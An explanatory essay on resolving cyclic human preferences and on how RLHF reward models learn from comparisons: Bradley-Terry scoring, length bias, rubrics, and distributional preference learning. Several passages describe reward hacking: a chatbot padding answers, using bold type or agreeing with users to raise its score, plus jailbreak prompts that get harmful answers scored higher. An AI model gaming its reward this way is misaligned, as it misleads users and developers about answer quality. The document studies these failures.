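A reader of Aird's post asked whether curl should be removed at all. If the points on the map are states of the world, a person may reasonably want to move through them in a circle or a spiral, but a cycle is inconsistent if the points are complete histories. The job-seeker, for example, might want a few years of good pay, then a few of interesting work, then a few with more free time. In that case, the analyst should ask her to compare careers instead of single jobs.

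### One cycle, several rankings

The analyst now has three rankings. The job-seeker's original weights gave A, B, C; reversing the weakest preference gave B, C, A; and the split into two parts gave B, A, C.

Her margins add up to 41 around the cycle instead of zero, and each ranking comes from subtracting those 41 points from different comparisons. The table shows the resulting margins, with a minus sign where the preference is reversed.

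| Where the 41 points come off | A over B | B over C | C over A | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (her answers) | 4 | 25 | 12 | None |
| A against B | −37 | 25 | 12 | B, C, A |
| C against A | 4 | 25 | −29 | A, B, C |
| B against C | 4 | −16 | 12 | C, A, B |
| Equally from all three | −9.7 | 11.3 | −1.7 | B, A, C |

Any of the three jobs can rank first, depending on which comparison the analyst distrusts. An analyst who reverses the weakest preference assumes that a 4-point lead is the easiest to give up. One who returns to the original weights assumes that the job-seeker went wrong by letting her weights shift when she compared C with A. One who spreads the correction evenly has no reason to distrust one comparison more than another.

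These assumptions may be partly factual. If she was tired when she compared C with A, that is a reason to distrust that answer. But if she made all three comparisons carefully and stands by them, no further fact about her answers determines the right repair. Someone must then choose which of her preferences to override. An analyst who simply accepts the software's repair makes that choice for her, so it would be better to show her the table.

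### Asking again

Before trying to repair a cycle, the analyst can return to the interview and ask about it. In *Irrationality and Indecision*, Sandmann (2023) describes a student, Sophie, who prefers physics to philosophy, philosophy to political science, and political science to physics. She then realises that a philosophy degree would let her take classes on quantum theory, the part of physics that interests her most. She now prefers philosophy to both other subjects, which removes the cycle. Sophie might also discover an option she had not considered, such as mathematics, and prefer it to all three.

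The job-seeker can look for something similar. If she decides that the weights she used to compare C and A are right for every comparison, her ranking becomes C, B, A. If she thinks the shift was a mistake, it goes back to A, B, C. Either way, she has changed her preferences for a reason that she can state and that no formula could have given her.

Describing the options differently is risky because it can remove almost any cycle. The job-seeker could say that "A when I could have had C" differs from "A when I could have had B". Her three preferences would then concern six different things and no longer conflict. But the same move would make every possible set of preferences consistent. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if a rational person may care about the difference. Sandmann is less strict, because Sophie only has to satisfy herself, though he would want stricter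 standards for choices with serious moral consequences. The analyst can at least check that a new description also affects other choices, as Sophie's interest in quantum theory would affect her choice of university.

The cycle may also result from the way the analyst asks. Someone who has to rank all three jobs at once can't give a cyclic answer, because any list has a top and a bottom, so a consistent list is no evidence that the person's pairwise preferences are consistent. Someone whose pairwise choices form a cycle may still be able to make a list, and the students in Butler and Pogrebna's experiment often reversed a pairwise choice when they ranked three lotteries together.

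The analyst should trust the question that most resembles the actual decision. If the job-seeker has all three offers at once, the analyst should ask about all three together. If she must accept or refuse each offer before the next one arrives, comparisons between pairs are closer to the choices she will face. Baumann would object that people can judge three options only by comparing pairs. If he is right, asking about all three together merely hides the cycle, and the job-seeker may feel the conflict again after she has signed.

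### Treating the cycle as indecision

Nobody can pump money out of Sophie, because she chooses a subject only once. Sandmann argues that she still has a problem, because she wants to justify her choice to herself and can't. Whichever subject she considers, she prefers another. He calls this a justificatory impasse. She is only provisionally undecided if she finds a way out, for instance by learning more about the subjects or by settling for a weaker justification, and solidly undecided if further thought changes nothing.

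A person whose preferences form a cycle can't justify taking any of the three jobs, unlike someone who is indifferent between them and could justify taking any. The analyst can tell the two apart by adding 100 dollars a year to job A. Someone who is indifferent would then choose A, but the job-seeker would still prefer C to A.

Sandmann suggests that someone in this position might pick at random, with an equal chance for each option. He grants that this may not satisfy a person who wanted a reason. A stronger objection is that equal chances don't reflect how much she prefers one option to another. Job B loses to A by 4 points but beats C by 25. On average, it beats a random pick from the three jobs by (25 − 4)/3 = 7 points, so by her own margins she should take B instead.

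A lottery can also take the strengths into account. If each job's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two, A gets 25/41, B gets 12/41 and C gets 4/41, or about 61%, 29% and 10%. No job then beats the lottery on average. But few people would want to choose a career this way, and if someone accepts the result only if she likes it, she has learned which job she wants from her own reaction.

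Describing a cycle as indecision matches how it feels and gives the client a reason to keep thinking instead of accepting whatever ranking the analyst computes. But it offers little help once she has finished thinking, or if she has to decide before then.

### Accepting the cycle

Some philosophers think that a cycle can be rational. Baumann's example is Fred, who plans to buy a slice of pizza for 2 dollars. Spaghetti, which he likes much better, costs 4 dollars, and saltimbocca, which he likes better still, costs 6. A difference of 2 dollars hardly matters to him, so he prefers the spaghetti to the pizza and the saltimbocca to the spaghetti. But the difference of 4 dollars between the saltimbocca and the pizza does matter to him, so he prefers the pizza to the saltimbocca.

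Baumann gives each of Fred's comparisons a number for taste and a number for price. Moving from pizza to spaghetti gains 0.3 for taste and loses 0.001 for price, and so does moving from spaghetti to saltimbocca. Moving from saltimbocca back to pizza loses 0.6 for taste but gains 0.799 for price. Each move therefore has a positive total. This happens because Fred values price differences non-linearly: saving 4 dollars matters far more than twice as much to him as saving 2. Baumann concludes that cycles can be rational when a person cares about at least two things and values differences in at least one of them non-linearly. He doesn't extend this conclusion to someone who judges fruit by taste alone and still has a cycle.

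Fred could try to remove the cycle by valuing each meal separately and comparing the totals, but Baumann argues that nothing has a value except in comparison with something else. Fred could instead compare every meal with the same alternative, such as skipping lunch, and rank the meals by the results. That ranking would contain no cycle, although it might disagree with some of his direct comparisons.

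The objection that seems hardest to answer does not depend on anyone exploiting the cycle. Suppose a die roll decides which job the job-seeker gets, under one of two plans.

| Roll | Red plan | Blue plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | A | B |
| 3 or 4 | B | C |
| 5 or 6 | C | A |

Whatever she rolls, she prefers the job she gets under the red plan, so she should prefer the red plan, even though both plans give her the same one-in-three chance of each job. Baumann discusses this case and accepts that anyone who defends cycles must modify the principle that an option is better if it turns out better in every circumstance, but he doesn't say how. Having to modify this principle is a serious drawback, because it is one of the most plausible in the theory of choice.

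Other defences rest on different kinds of cases. In Warren Quinn's 1990 puzzle of the self-torturer, a man wears a device that gives him a constant electric current. Each week he can get 10,000 dollars for turning it up by a step too small to feel, but he can never turn it down. Every step seems worth taking, yet he ends up in such pain that he would give back all the money to return to the start. In Baumann's milder version, a person earns a cent for each extra grain of sugar in her coffee. She always prefers one more grain and one more cent, but she would rather have a single grain than 10,000 grains and 100 dollars.

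The weak point is the claim that a single step makes no difference. Gustafsson points out that people can also notice differences indirectly. If coffee with one lump of sugar tastes different from coffee with three, but two lumps taste the same as three, then people can tell one lump from two by comparing each with three. Similarly, the man may be unable to tell step 10 from step 11 directly, but find that 11 feels different from step 1 while 10 doesn't. He therefore has some reason to count the step as a harm. This doesn't tell him where to stop, and Quinn advised choosing a reasonable stopping point in advance and keeping to it.

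The philosopher Larry Temkin, who has written at length against transitivity, thinks the considerations that matter, and how much they matter, can depend on which two options are being compared. Three days of severe torture may be better than a much longer period of slightly milder pain, which may be better than a still longer period of even milder pain. Such a series ends with a hangnail that lasts a very long time, and that seems better than the torture. Baumann objects that losing transitivity is no surprise if the rules change from one comparison to the next. He also doubts that anyone can trade intensity of pain against duration as precisely as the argument requires.

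The same objection applies to the job-seeker, whose cycle comes from weights that shift between comparisons. Baumann's defence would fit her case better if her weights were fixed and large advantages counted for less than their full size, as in the earlier calculation with square roots.

Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit argued in 1988 that cycles can also be reasonable when an option's value depends on what the person rejects, as it does for the broker who earns a reward for beating a rival portfolio. One objection is that his preferences between outcomes contain no cycle, because "A, having beaten B" and "A, having lost to C" are different outcomes. This finer description is legitimate here because the reward differs, so the cycle is harmless and is not an example of inconsistent values.

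Someone who accepts a cycle still has to choose. Baumann says she should just pick one of the options, since none is best. She can still rule out some options, though. Gustafsson discusses a rule that excludes an option if the person prefers some other option both to it and to everything it beats. The rule allows the job-seeker to take A, B or C, but not A with 20 dollars less, because she prefers A to the reduced version and to every job the reduced version beats.

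### When each response fits

Asking again takes little effort and should nearly always come first, especially when the client has only a few options. It is also the only response that can uncover a cause the analyst missed. It stops being useful when new descriptions no longer affect any other choice, or when the client starts saying whatever will end the interview.

Reversing a single preference makes sense if the client doubts it, or if she made that comparison in worse conditions than the others. A weak preference is also a reasonable candidate, but the analyst should get her agreement before dropping it. Scores from the Hodge decomposition are better suited to long lists with many noisy comparisons and no obvious one to reverse. The analyst should report the circulating share along with the ranking, because the ranking summarises the answers well when that share is 5% but is mostly a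 product of the method when it is 71%.

If the client will choose only once and still stands by all three preferences, she can treat herself as undecided or accept the cycle. The two are much the same in practice, since either way she excludes the clearly worse options and picks one of the rest. She shouldn't pay for more analysis in the hope of finding a best option, because her preferences don't contain one.

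Repeated choices are different because a manager who reallocates a budget every month could go round a cycle and pay for each switch, without anyone setting out to exploit him. He needs a fixed ranking or a firm rule against switching back, even if he thinks each of his preferences is reasonable.

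## Learning separate causes and weights from human feedback

An analyst can keep questioning one client until the causes of her preferences are clear. The developer of an AI chatbot usually has only a large collection of comparisons in which people picked one of two answers to the same prompt, mostly without saying why. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

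### One score for every cause

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe the standard way to train a reward model. The model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two answers' scores into the chance that a person picks the first. Training then adjusts the model to make the following loss as small as possible, added up over all the comparisons:

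loss = −log P(preferred over rejected) = log(1 + exp(−[r(preferred) − r(rejected)])).

Suppose the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. The model then gives the person's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the score of the preferred answer and lowering the other. The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 points to every answer to a prompt would change neither.

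The score has no separate parts for accuracy, tone or length. If someone picks a 300-word answer over a 150-word one because it is more accurate, the recorded choice is equally consistent with a preference for long answers. When the longer answer is usually the more accurate one, the model can reduce its loss by rewarding length. The chatbot can then raise its score by padding its answers, which is easier than getting them right.

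According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer answers are systematically over-represented among the preferred answers in human preference datasets, and reward models' scores have correlated with length, regardless of content quality, since RLHF was first used on language models. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) summarises an experiment by Singhal and colleagues that rewarded length alone. This reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF had brought over the earlier stage of training, in which a chatbot imitates example answers.

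A developer can subtract the part of each reward score that answer length predicts. Huang and colleagues did this for 33 reward models, and the models' average score on a standard benchmark rose by 3.11 points. But length is sometimes a good reason to prefer an answer, such as when the user asked for a thorough explanation. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites Bu and colleagues' study of two other corrections. Both made the scores depend less on length, but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer answer.

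### Rating each attribute

The most direct remedy is to collect a separate rating for each attribute. For example, raters score an answer once for truthfulness and again for how well it follows the instructions. A model learns to predict each rating from the text, and a second step finds the weights that best reproduce people's overall choices. This is the additive model with fitted weights, applied to answers instead of jobs.

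If people agree on the ratings but prefer different answers, the developer can see that they weigh the attributes differently, which a single score would not show.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* that ratings cost more than comparisons, and that using a language model to produce them can introduce the model's biases. Ratings of different attributes also tend to rise and fall together. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with ratings by a GPT model, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found a correlation of 0.63 between truthfulness and following instructions. Most answers are therefore good at both or bad at both, so comparisons between them provide little evidence of how people would trade one against the other.

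The developer first chooses the attributes, then either fits their weights to people's choices or sets the weights directly.

### Written rubrics

A rubric divides the judgement more finely. For a summary of a medical trial, an expert might write three items: it states the main result (5 points), it gives the number of patients (2 points), and it has fewer than 100 words (1 point). A person or a language model checks each item separately and adds up the points. A summary that meets the first two items but is too long gets 7 out of 8. The developer can see which point it lost, and can use the totals as rewards in training.

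Whoever writes the rubric sets the weights, perhaps without noticing. If three items concern the patients and one concerns the result, and each is worth one point, the patients get three-quarters of the weight, which is the same problem as with split attributes.

Some developers write general principles instead of rubric items for each prompt. In constitutional AI, a language model compares answers using a short list of such principles. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that the principles are usually vague, and that nothing determines which has priority when several apply to the same answer. The points in a rubric set these priorities, but someone has to write a rubric for each kind of request.

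### Components found in ordinary comparisons

Luo and colleagues tried to learn several attributes from comparisons alone, without ratings. Their method, decomposed reward models, starts from the list of numbers a language model uses internally to represent a prompt and an answer. In the smallest model they used, this list has 2,048 numbers. For each of about 550,000 comparisons, they subtracted the rejected answer's numbers from the preferred answer's. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Each direction gives a separate score for any answer.

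To adapt the model to a user, the method takes a few of her comparisons and gives component i the weight

kᵢ = exp(−Lᵢ) / [exp(−L₁) + … + exp(−Lₙ)],

where Lᵢ is the average loss when component i alone predicts her choices. If there were only two components, with losses of 0.31 and 1.31, they would get weights of 73% and 27%. The user therefore sets the weights through her choices, though she never sees them.

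The researchers tested this on five criteria, including humour and scientific rigour. For each criterion, they used five comparisons to set the weights of 100 components and then predicted the results of other comparisons. The table shows the average percentage of correct predictions when starting from each of two reward models.

| Scores used | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One trained score | 71.4 | 84.4 |
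| Random directions, first type | 84.8 | 82.3 |
| Random directions, second type | 77.1 | 87.5 |
| Principal components | 90.0 | 93.1 |

The principal components did best, but comparing them with the single score is a little unfair because that score couldn't adapt to the criterion. Random directions could adapt, and with Gemma one type of random direction achieved about 70% of the improvement. Much of the benefit with Gemma came from fitting weights to a handful of examples, regardless of which components were used.

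The components also do not each represent a separate cause. With Gemma, the same component was the best predictor of humour (96%) and one of the two best predictors of user-friendliness (80%). The researchers did not work out what each component stands for, and they warn that some could capture harmful preferences.

The components also depend little on people's choices. If someone had preferred the other answer in a pair, the difference would have the opposite sign, but the formula for the components multiplies each difference by itself, which removes the sign. The components therefore describe how answers differ, and people's preferences affect only the weights. Each simulated user in the test also cared about only one criterion. Five comparisons may not be enough for a real person who cares about several, and even in this test the results were unstable with three comparisons.

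### Asking people which features mattered

A developer who can still reach the people making the comparisons can ask for their reasons. In *Let Me At Least Learn What You Really Like* (2020), a person scores each plan and names the features she liked or disliked. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* adds questions about features to ordinary comparisons. Its example is a user who judges mushrooms by a weighted sum of colour, shape and weight. If she prefers a mushroom that differs from the other in all three respects, any of them could be the cause. If she says she likes its colour and shape, the learning algorithm can attribute her choice to those two and infer that she may not care how heavy it is.

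This inference reduces the number of questions needed, but people also leave things out for other reasons. The two mushrooms may have weighed about the same, or she may not have thought about their weight, just as the MBA students overlooked some of their own objectives. An algorithm that assumes people don't care about what they leave out would give such attributes too little weight.

This method gives the person the most direct control of these methods over the weights, so any mistakes she makes about her own motives also go directly into the model. The developer can check for these mistakes as the analyst did with the jobs, by asking her to choose between two mushrooms that differ only in colour.

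He might also infer people's values from what they say in passing. In *AI and My Values* (2026), a language model drew up a profile of each participant's values from casual conversations, and the researchers compared it with the participant's answers to an established survey. The two agreed moderately, with a correlation of about 0.58. When participants saw both profiles without knowing which was which, 75% thought the survey represented their values better. The language model did well on ambiguous survey questions, some of which participants had misread, but it was at a disadvantage with values that never came up in conversation.

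### Describing what a dataset rewards

Developers often use comparisons that someone else collected years ago, so they can't ask the people who made them for their reasons. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) derives written principles that would explain the recorded choices, and uses AI annotators to evaluate those principles. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looks for features in the answers themselves, in three steps.

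First, the researchers turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtract one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each difference from a few features, on average four out of 32. Second, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and writes a description of it, such as "uses emojis". Another language model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results don't match it. Third, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when the difference in word count stays the same.

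The first two steps don't use people's choices, but they already show what a dataset can measure. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, people's choices can't show whether they like formality. The third step estimates the weights from the crowd's choices.

The researchers applied this to seven datasets. On LMArena, a website where users vote between chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset about helpful and harmless answers, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered the chance by 14 points. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers commonly merge such datasets, but the resulting weights may not fit any of the groups that gave the feedback.

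The features capture a good part of what matters to people, though not all of it. They predicted choices with a score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while an ordinary reward model scored 0.766. One dataset also included people's own explanations for their choices. A language model judged that the explanation matched at least one active feature in 60% of 5,000 comparisons, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

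A feature that predicts people's choices may not cause them, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability predicted a 34-point lower chance of an answer winning. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts, so people probably disliked the digression. Hostility to environmentalism seems less likely, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalise sustainability in conversations where it matters.

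Knowing the features lets a developer selectively override people's preferences. In the LMArena data, the researchers reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs where a refusal had most clearly lost to an unsafe answer. A reward model trained on the corrected data answered 46.2% of a set of safety questions correctly, up from 8.9% (guessing would get 25%), with no loss in other areas.

Individuals can also set some of the weights. Annotators disagreed most about whether answers should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most favoured lists, but an estimated 18% favoured paragraphs. When Movva and colleagues refitted this one weight for each annotator, using up to 16 of that person's conversations, prediction improved by at most 1.1 points. The gain is small, but adjusting only this weight gives users the layout they like without also tailoring answers to their politics.

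### Altering one thing at a time

To find out whether length itself affects a reward model's score, a developer can create a counterfactual pair, two answers that differ in one attribute. For example, the developer can pad a 150-word answer to 300 words without adding any information. If the reward model gives the original 2.0 and the padded version 2.6, the padding caused the increase. This test finds a cause of the model's score, which may not be a cause of people's preferences. To test those, the developer has to show both versions to people.

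Altered answers can also go into the training data. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes two methods, RRM and CROME. RRM adds examples that go against a misleading pattern, such as pairs in which the shorter answer is better. CROME alters attributes that should matter and trains on the results, so that those attributes have more influence on the score. For example, a developer might insert a factual error into a good answer and train the model to score the original higher.

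Other methods work on the model instead of the data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the model's internal representation of an answer into features that should affect the reward and features that shouldn't, such as length or style, and filters out the second group. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects a trained model while it is in use. It measures biases by counting, for example, characters, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks.

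In all of these methods, the developer decides which attributes deserve no weight. The job-seeker could decide for herself whether prestige should count, but the people who made these comparisons usually don't get to choose which attributes count, and some of them may really want longer answers.

Removing one misleading attribute can also increase the influence of others. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes how this happens when a reward model relies on several correlated features that each carry some information about quality. For example, once padding is no longer rewarded, training may lead the chatbot to use more bold type or agree more with the user. Corrections can even make a bias worse. In one test in *One Bias After Another* (2026), a correction raised the correlation between scores and length from 0.37 to 0.44.

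It's also hard to change one feature of an answer without changing another. For example, lengthening an answer makes it more complete if the extra words add information, and wordier if they don't. The right length also depends on the task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that a summary should be more concise than creative writing, so no single weight on conciseness suits both.

### What has to be true of the data

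Most comparisons come from ordinary use, without any deliberate changes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list conditions under which such data can still show how people would judge answers they haven't seen:

- The recorded choice is the person's response to the two answers in the record.
- No hidden factor affects both which answers people see and which they prefer.
- The features that the model extracts from the text include everything that affects people's judgement.
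- Every combination of those features can occur in the data.

The second condition often fails because people write their own prompts. Medical experts ask technical questions, get answers full of jargon, and like them. Patients rarely see such answers, so a model trained without data on who is asking could predict that users in general like medical jargon.

To test the last condition, the researchers simulated people who gave truthfulness a weight of 1/4 and following instructions a weight of 3/4. They trained reward models on the texts and the simulated choices, but not the ratings, and varied how strongly the two attributes were correlated. The table shows the percentage of new choices each model predicted correctly.

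| Correlation between the attributes in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on answers with the same correlation | 69.3 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| Tested on answers with a negative correlation | 64.5 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 57.8 |

Accuracy hardly changes in the first row, so a developer who tests the model on more of the same data would notice nothing. The second row covers answers that tend to be good on one attribute and bad on the other, so the weights decide the outcome. Accuracy on these answers falls steadily as the correlation in training rises. The real correlation in UltraFeedback is 0.63, close to the one in the third column.

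A second experiment dealt with people's aims. In HH-RLHF, answers to ordinary requests are judged for helpfulness, and answers to attempts to provoke harmful output are judged for harmlessness. The researchers told each model which aim applied and asked it to predict judgements for the swapped combinations, such as the helpfulness of an answer to a harmful request. When the training data contained no swapped combinations, three different models all scored below 55%, barely better than guessing. Accuracy improved when the researchers added some, improved further with a separate output for each aim, and improved again when training also discouraged the model from relying on the type of prompt. These results are encouraging, but the swapped judgements were synthetic, and real datasets seldom record what a person was trying to achieve.

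Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that better models can't make up for badly chosen data. They want developers to vary features deliberately when collecting comparisons, much as the analyst did with her eight imaginary jobs.

### Asking which value is wiser

A person's choice between two answers about abortion may show only which side they are on. Klingefjord and colleagues developed a procedure called moral graph elicitation to find out what people care about behind such positions.

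The study recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three hypothetical questions to a chatbot, from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, or someone asking which weapons the January 6th rioters had used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about how a chatbot should respond. If someone began with a slogan, GPT-4 asked what they pay attention to when they make such a choice themselves, or what a person they admire would pay attention to.

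Like Keeney's method, the interview leaves out criteria that are only means to an end. The remaining criteria go on a "values card", which the participant can edit. For instance, someone who starts from religious authority may end up with a card about helping the girl find more experienced people in her life. The interview produced a card for 97% of participants.

The researchers then compared the values. They counted one value as wiser than another in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second, because the first clarifies what was important about the second or balances it with other concerns. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and each participant read three and said whether the person in each story had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the less wise value to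 the wiser one. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, including one small cycle whose arrows they ignored when they combined the results.

The graph has no numerical weights. The researchers used PageRank, an algorithm originally developed to rank web pages, to find the leading values in each context. If participants consider A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then A and D have each won once. PageRank puts D first because A's win over B also counts toward D's score. The crowd sets the priorities, but the researchers choose the questions and GPT-4 writes the stories.

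PageRank may also help identify values that come from relevant experience. In 60 conversations, a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and the most common value in those conversations was "informed autonomy". As more votes came in, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a ranking by vote count. This is one value on one question, so it is only weak evidence that the method identifies expertise.

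Participants liked the procedure, which took a median of 15 minutes. Of those who took part, 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. The stories are a weak point. The researchers designed them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. One could check this by giving other participants a story in which the person moves in the opposite direction. If they also say the person became wiser, the arrow reflects the writing more than the values.

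It is also unknown whether the procedure would work outside the United States, or whether a chatbot trained on a moral graph would give better answers. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) builds on the idea and proposes using similarly structured descriptions of values for institutions as well as AI systems. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to train an open model within four to six months and have crowd workers evaluate it, but the grant's final report contains no results.

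## What human comparisons leave undetermined in AI training

A developer who trains a reward model on people's comparisons assumes that people mostly choose what they want. The developer has to make some assumption of this kind because behaviour alone can't establish what someone wants, however much of it one observes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this claim in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals are based on it.

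### One choice, two motives

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function, which scores what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many combinations of wants and mistakes can produce the same behaviour. If the job-seeker always takes job A over job B, she may want A and choose well, she may want B and always choose the job she likes less, or she may want neither and take A out of habit.

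The proof is to combine any reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour. The two together fit everything the person does.

Their more realistic example is a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, which beats everything Bob could hold except four tens, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. If Bob turns out to have a weaker hand, Alice either got what she wanted or misjudged him, and we can't tell which from her call.

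Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the person. A program in which the job-seeker wants A and picks the best option is about as long as one in which she wants to avoid A and picks the worst, because the two differ only by two minus signs. A program in which she wants nothing and follows a fixed habit is close to the shortest possible. A realistic account is probably longer, since it has to specify the strength of each of her biases, though the researchers argue for this without proving it.

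### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

The Bradley-Terry model rules out most of these explanations by assuming noisy rationality, which means that people usually choose the option they value more and make fewer mistakes when the difference in value is large. This works if the mistakes are random, but the model fits a bias that always pushes in the same direction as if it were a preference. For example, if it were fitted to the choices of the shoppers who compared identical stockings, it would assign a higher value to the pair on the right.

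Researchers can also include particular biases in the model. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues, who estimated people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. This approach corrects only for biases that the researchers thought to include.

More data can help, given some assumptions. An observer could watch Alice play when she knows Bob's hand. If she then calls only when she is ahead, she probably wants the money. But the observer has to assume that she wants the same thing in both games and isn't trying to lose in the second. The observer could also look at how Alice decides. An algorithm that calculates the odds from the cards and calls when they are good differs from one that reads Bob's behaviour and calls when he seems likely to win. Telling them apart requires knowing which parts of the algorithm, or of her brain, represent the cards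 and Bob.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points normative assumptions. People must share some of them, since they often agree about what another person wants and when that person has made a mistake. The analyst used one when she put less trust in the answers the job-seeker gave while tired.

### What a cycle does to a reward model

Noisy rationality has a separate problem when comparisons form a cycle. Suppose people compare three answers to the same prompt, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times out of three. This can happen even if nobody has cyclic preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that amounts to Condorcet's paradox, in which one rater ranks the answers A, B, C; another B, C, A; and a third C, A, B.

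In the Bradley-Terry model, A beats B two times in three only if A's score is log 2, or about 0.69, higher than B's. For B to beat C and C to beat A at the same rate, B's score must be 0.69 higher than C's, and C's must be 0.69 higher than A's. No scores can produce all three differences, because they would have to add up to zero, as with the job-seeker's totals, and all three are positive.

Munos and colleagues prove that the best fit instead matches each answer's average win rate. Here every answer wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one-third with the other, for an average of one-half. The fitted model therefore gives all three answers the same score and predicts even odds for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, while a model that predicted the true odds would have a loss of 0.637. A developer who looked only at the loss could easily mistake the cycle for a little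 extra noise.

The tie also depends on people seeing each pair equally often. Suppose the chatbot produces C a quarter as often as A or B. Pairs of A and B then come up four times as often as either of the other pairs, and the best fit ranks A first, C second and B last. It gives A a 56% chance of beating C, although people prefer C two times in three. Munos and colleagues prove that the scores always depend on how often each answer appears when the Bradley-Terry model can't fit people's preferences perfectly. Training changes which answers the chatbot produces, so a developer who then collects new comparisons may get a different ranking even if nobody has changed their mind.

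### Factors the reward model can't see

A single score can also mislead when there is no cycle. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model. Hidden context may be who the rater is, which instructions she received, or what day it is. The shifts of attention that changed the cake eater's preferences would also count.

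If there is unlimited data and every pair of answers is compared equally often, the scores fitted to human comparisons provably rank answers by their average win rate against the others. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. B gets the highest score because its average win rate is 70%, compared with 60% for A, even though most people prefer A to B.

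| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Answer B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Answer C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks B first, although most people prefer A to B. If nobody had compared C with anything, the model would have ranked A first. B may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but the developer never decided to favour compromises.

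Raters can also exploit this rule. If everyone in the larger group falsely claims to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and C's rises to 50%, so A wins with 60%.

The rule also leaves out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. So the chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts those who need the money.

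Suppose 80% of users are well off and gain 1 point from essay tips, while the other 20% are low-income students who gain 10 points from information about grants. Averaged over all users, the tips are worth 0.8 points and the grant information 2. But 80% of the comparisons favour the tips, so the tips get the higher score. If the low-income students gained only 2 points from the grant information, its average value would be 0.4 and the tips would be better on average, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. Bradley-Terry scores do recover it if hidden context acts like independent random noise that affects every answer in the same way, but here the grant information is worth much more to one group than to the other.

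Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores. A wide range suggests that something unseen affects how people judge that answer. They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they trained one version of their model on the helpfulness data alone, the text could explain 0.89 of the variation in scores. The figure was 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for both together. The method therefore detected the mixture without data on which instructions each rater had received.

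They also used the ranges to guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of data scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of these prompts. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range instead reduced the rate to 13.4% with their best version, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

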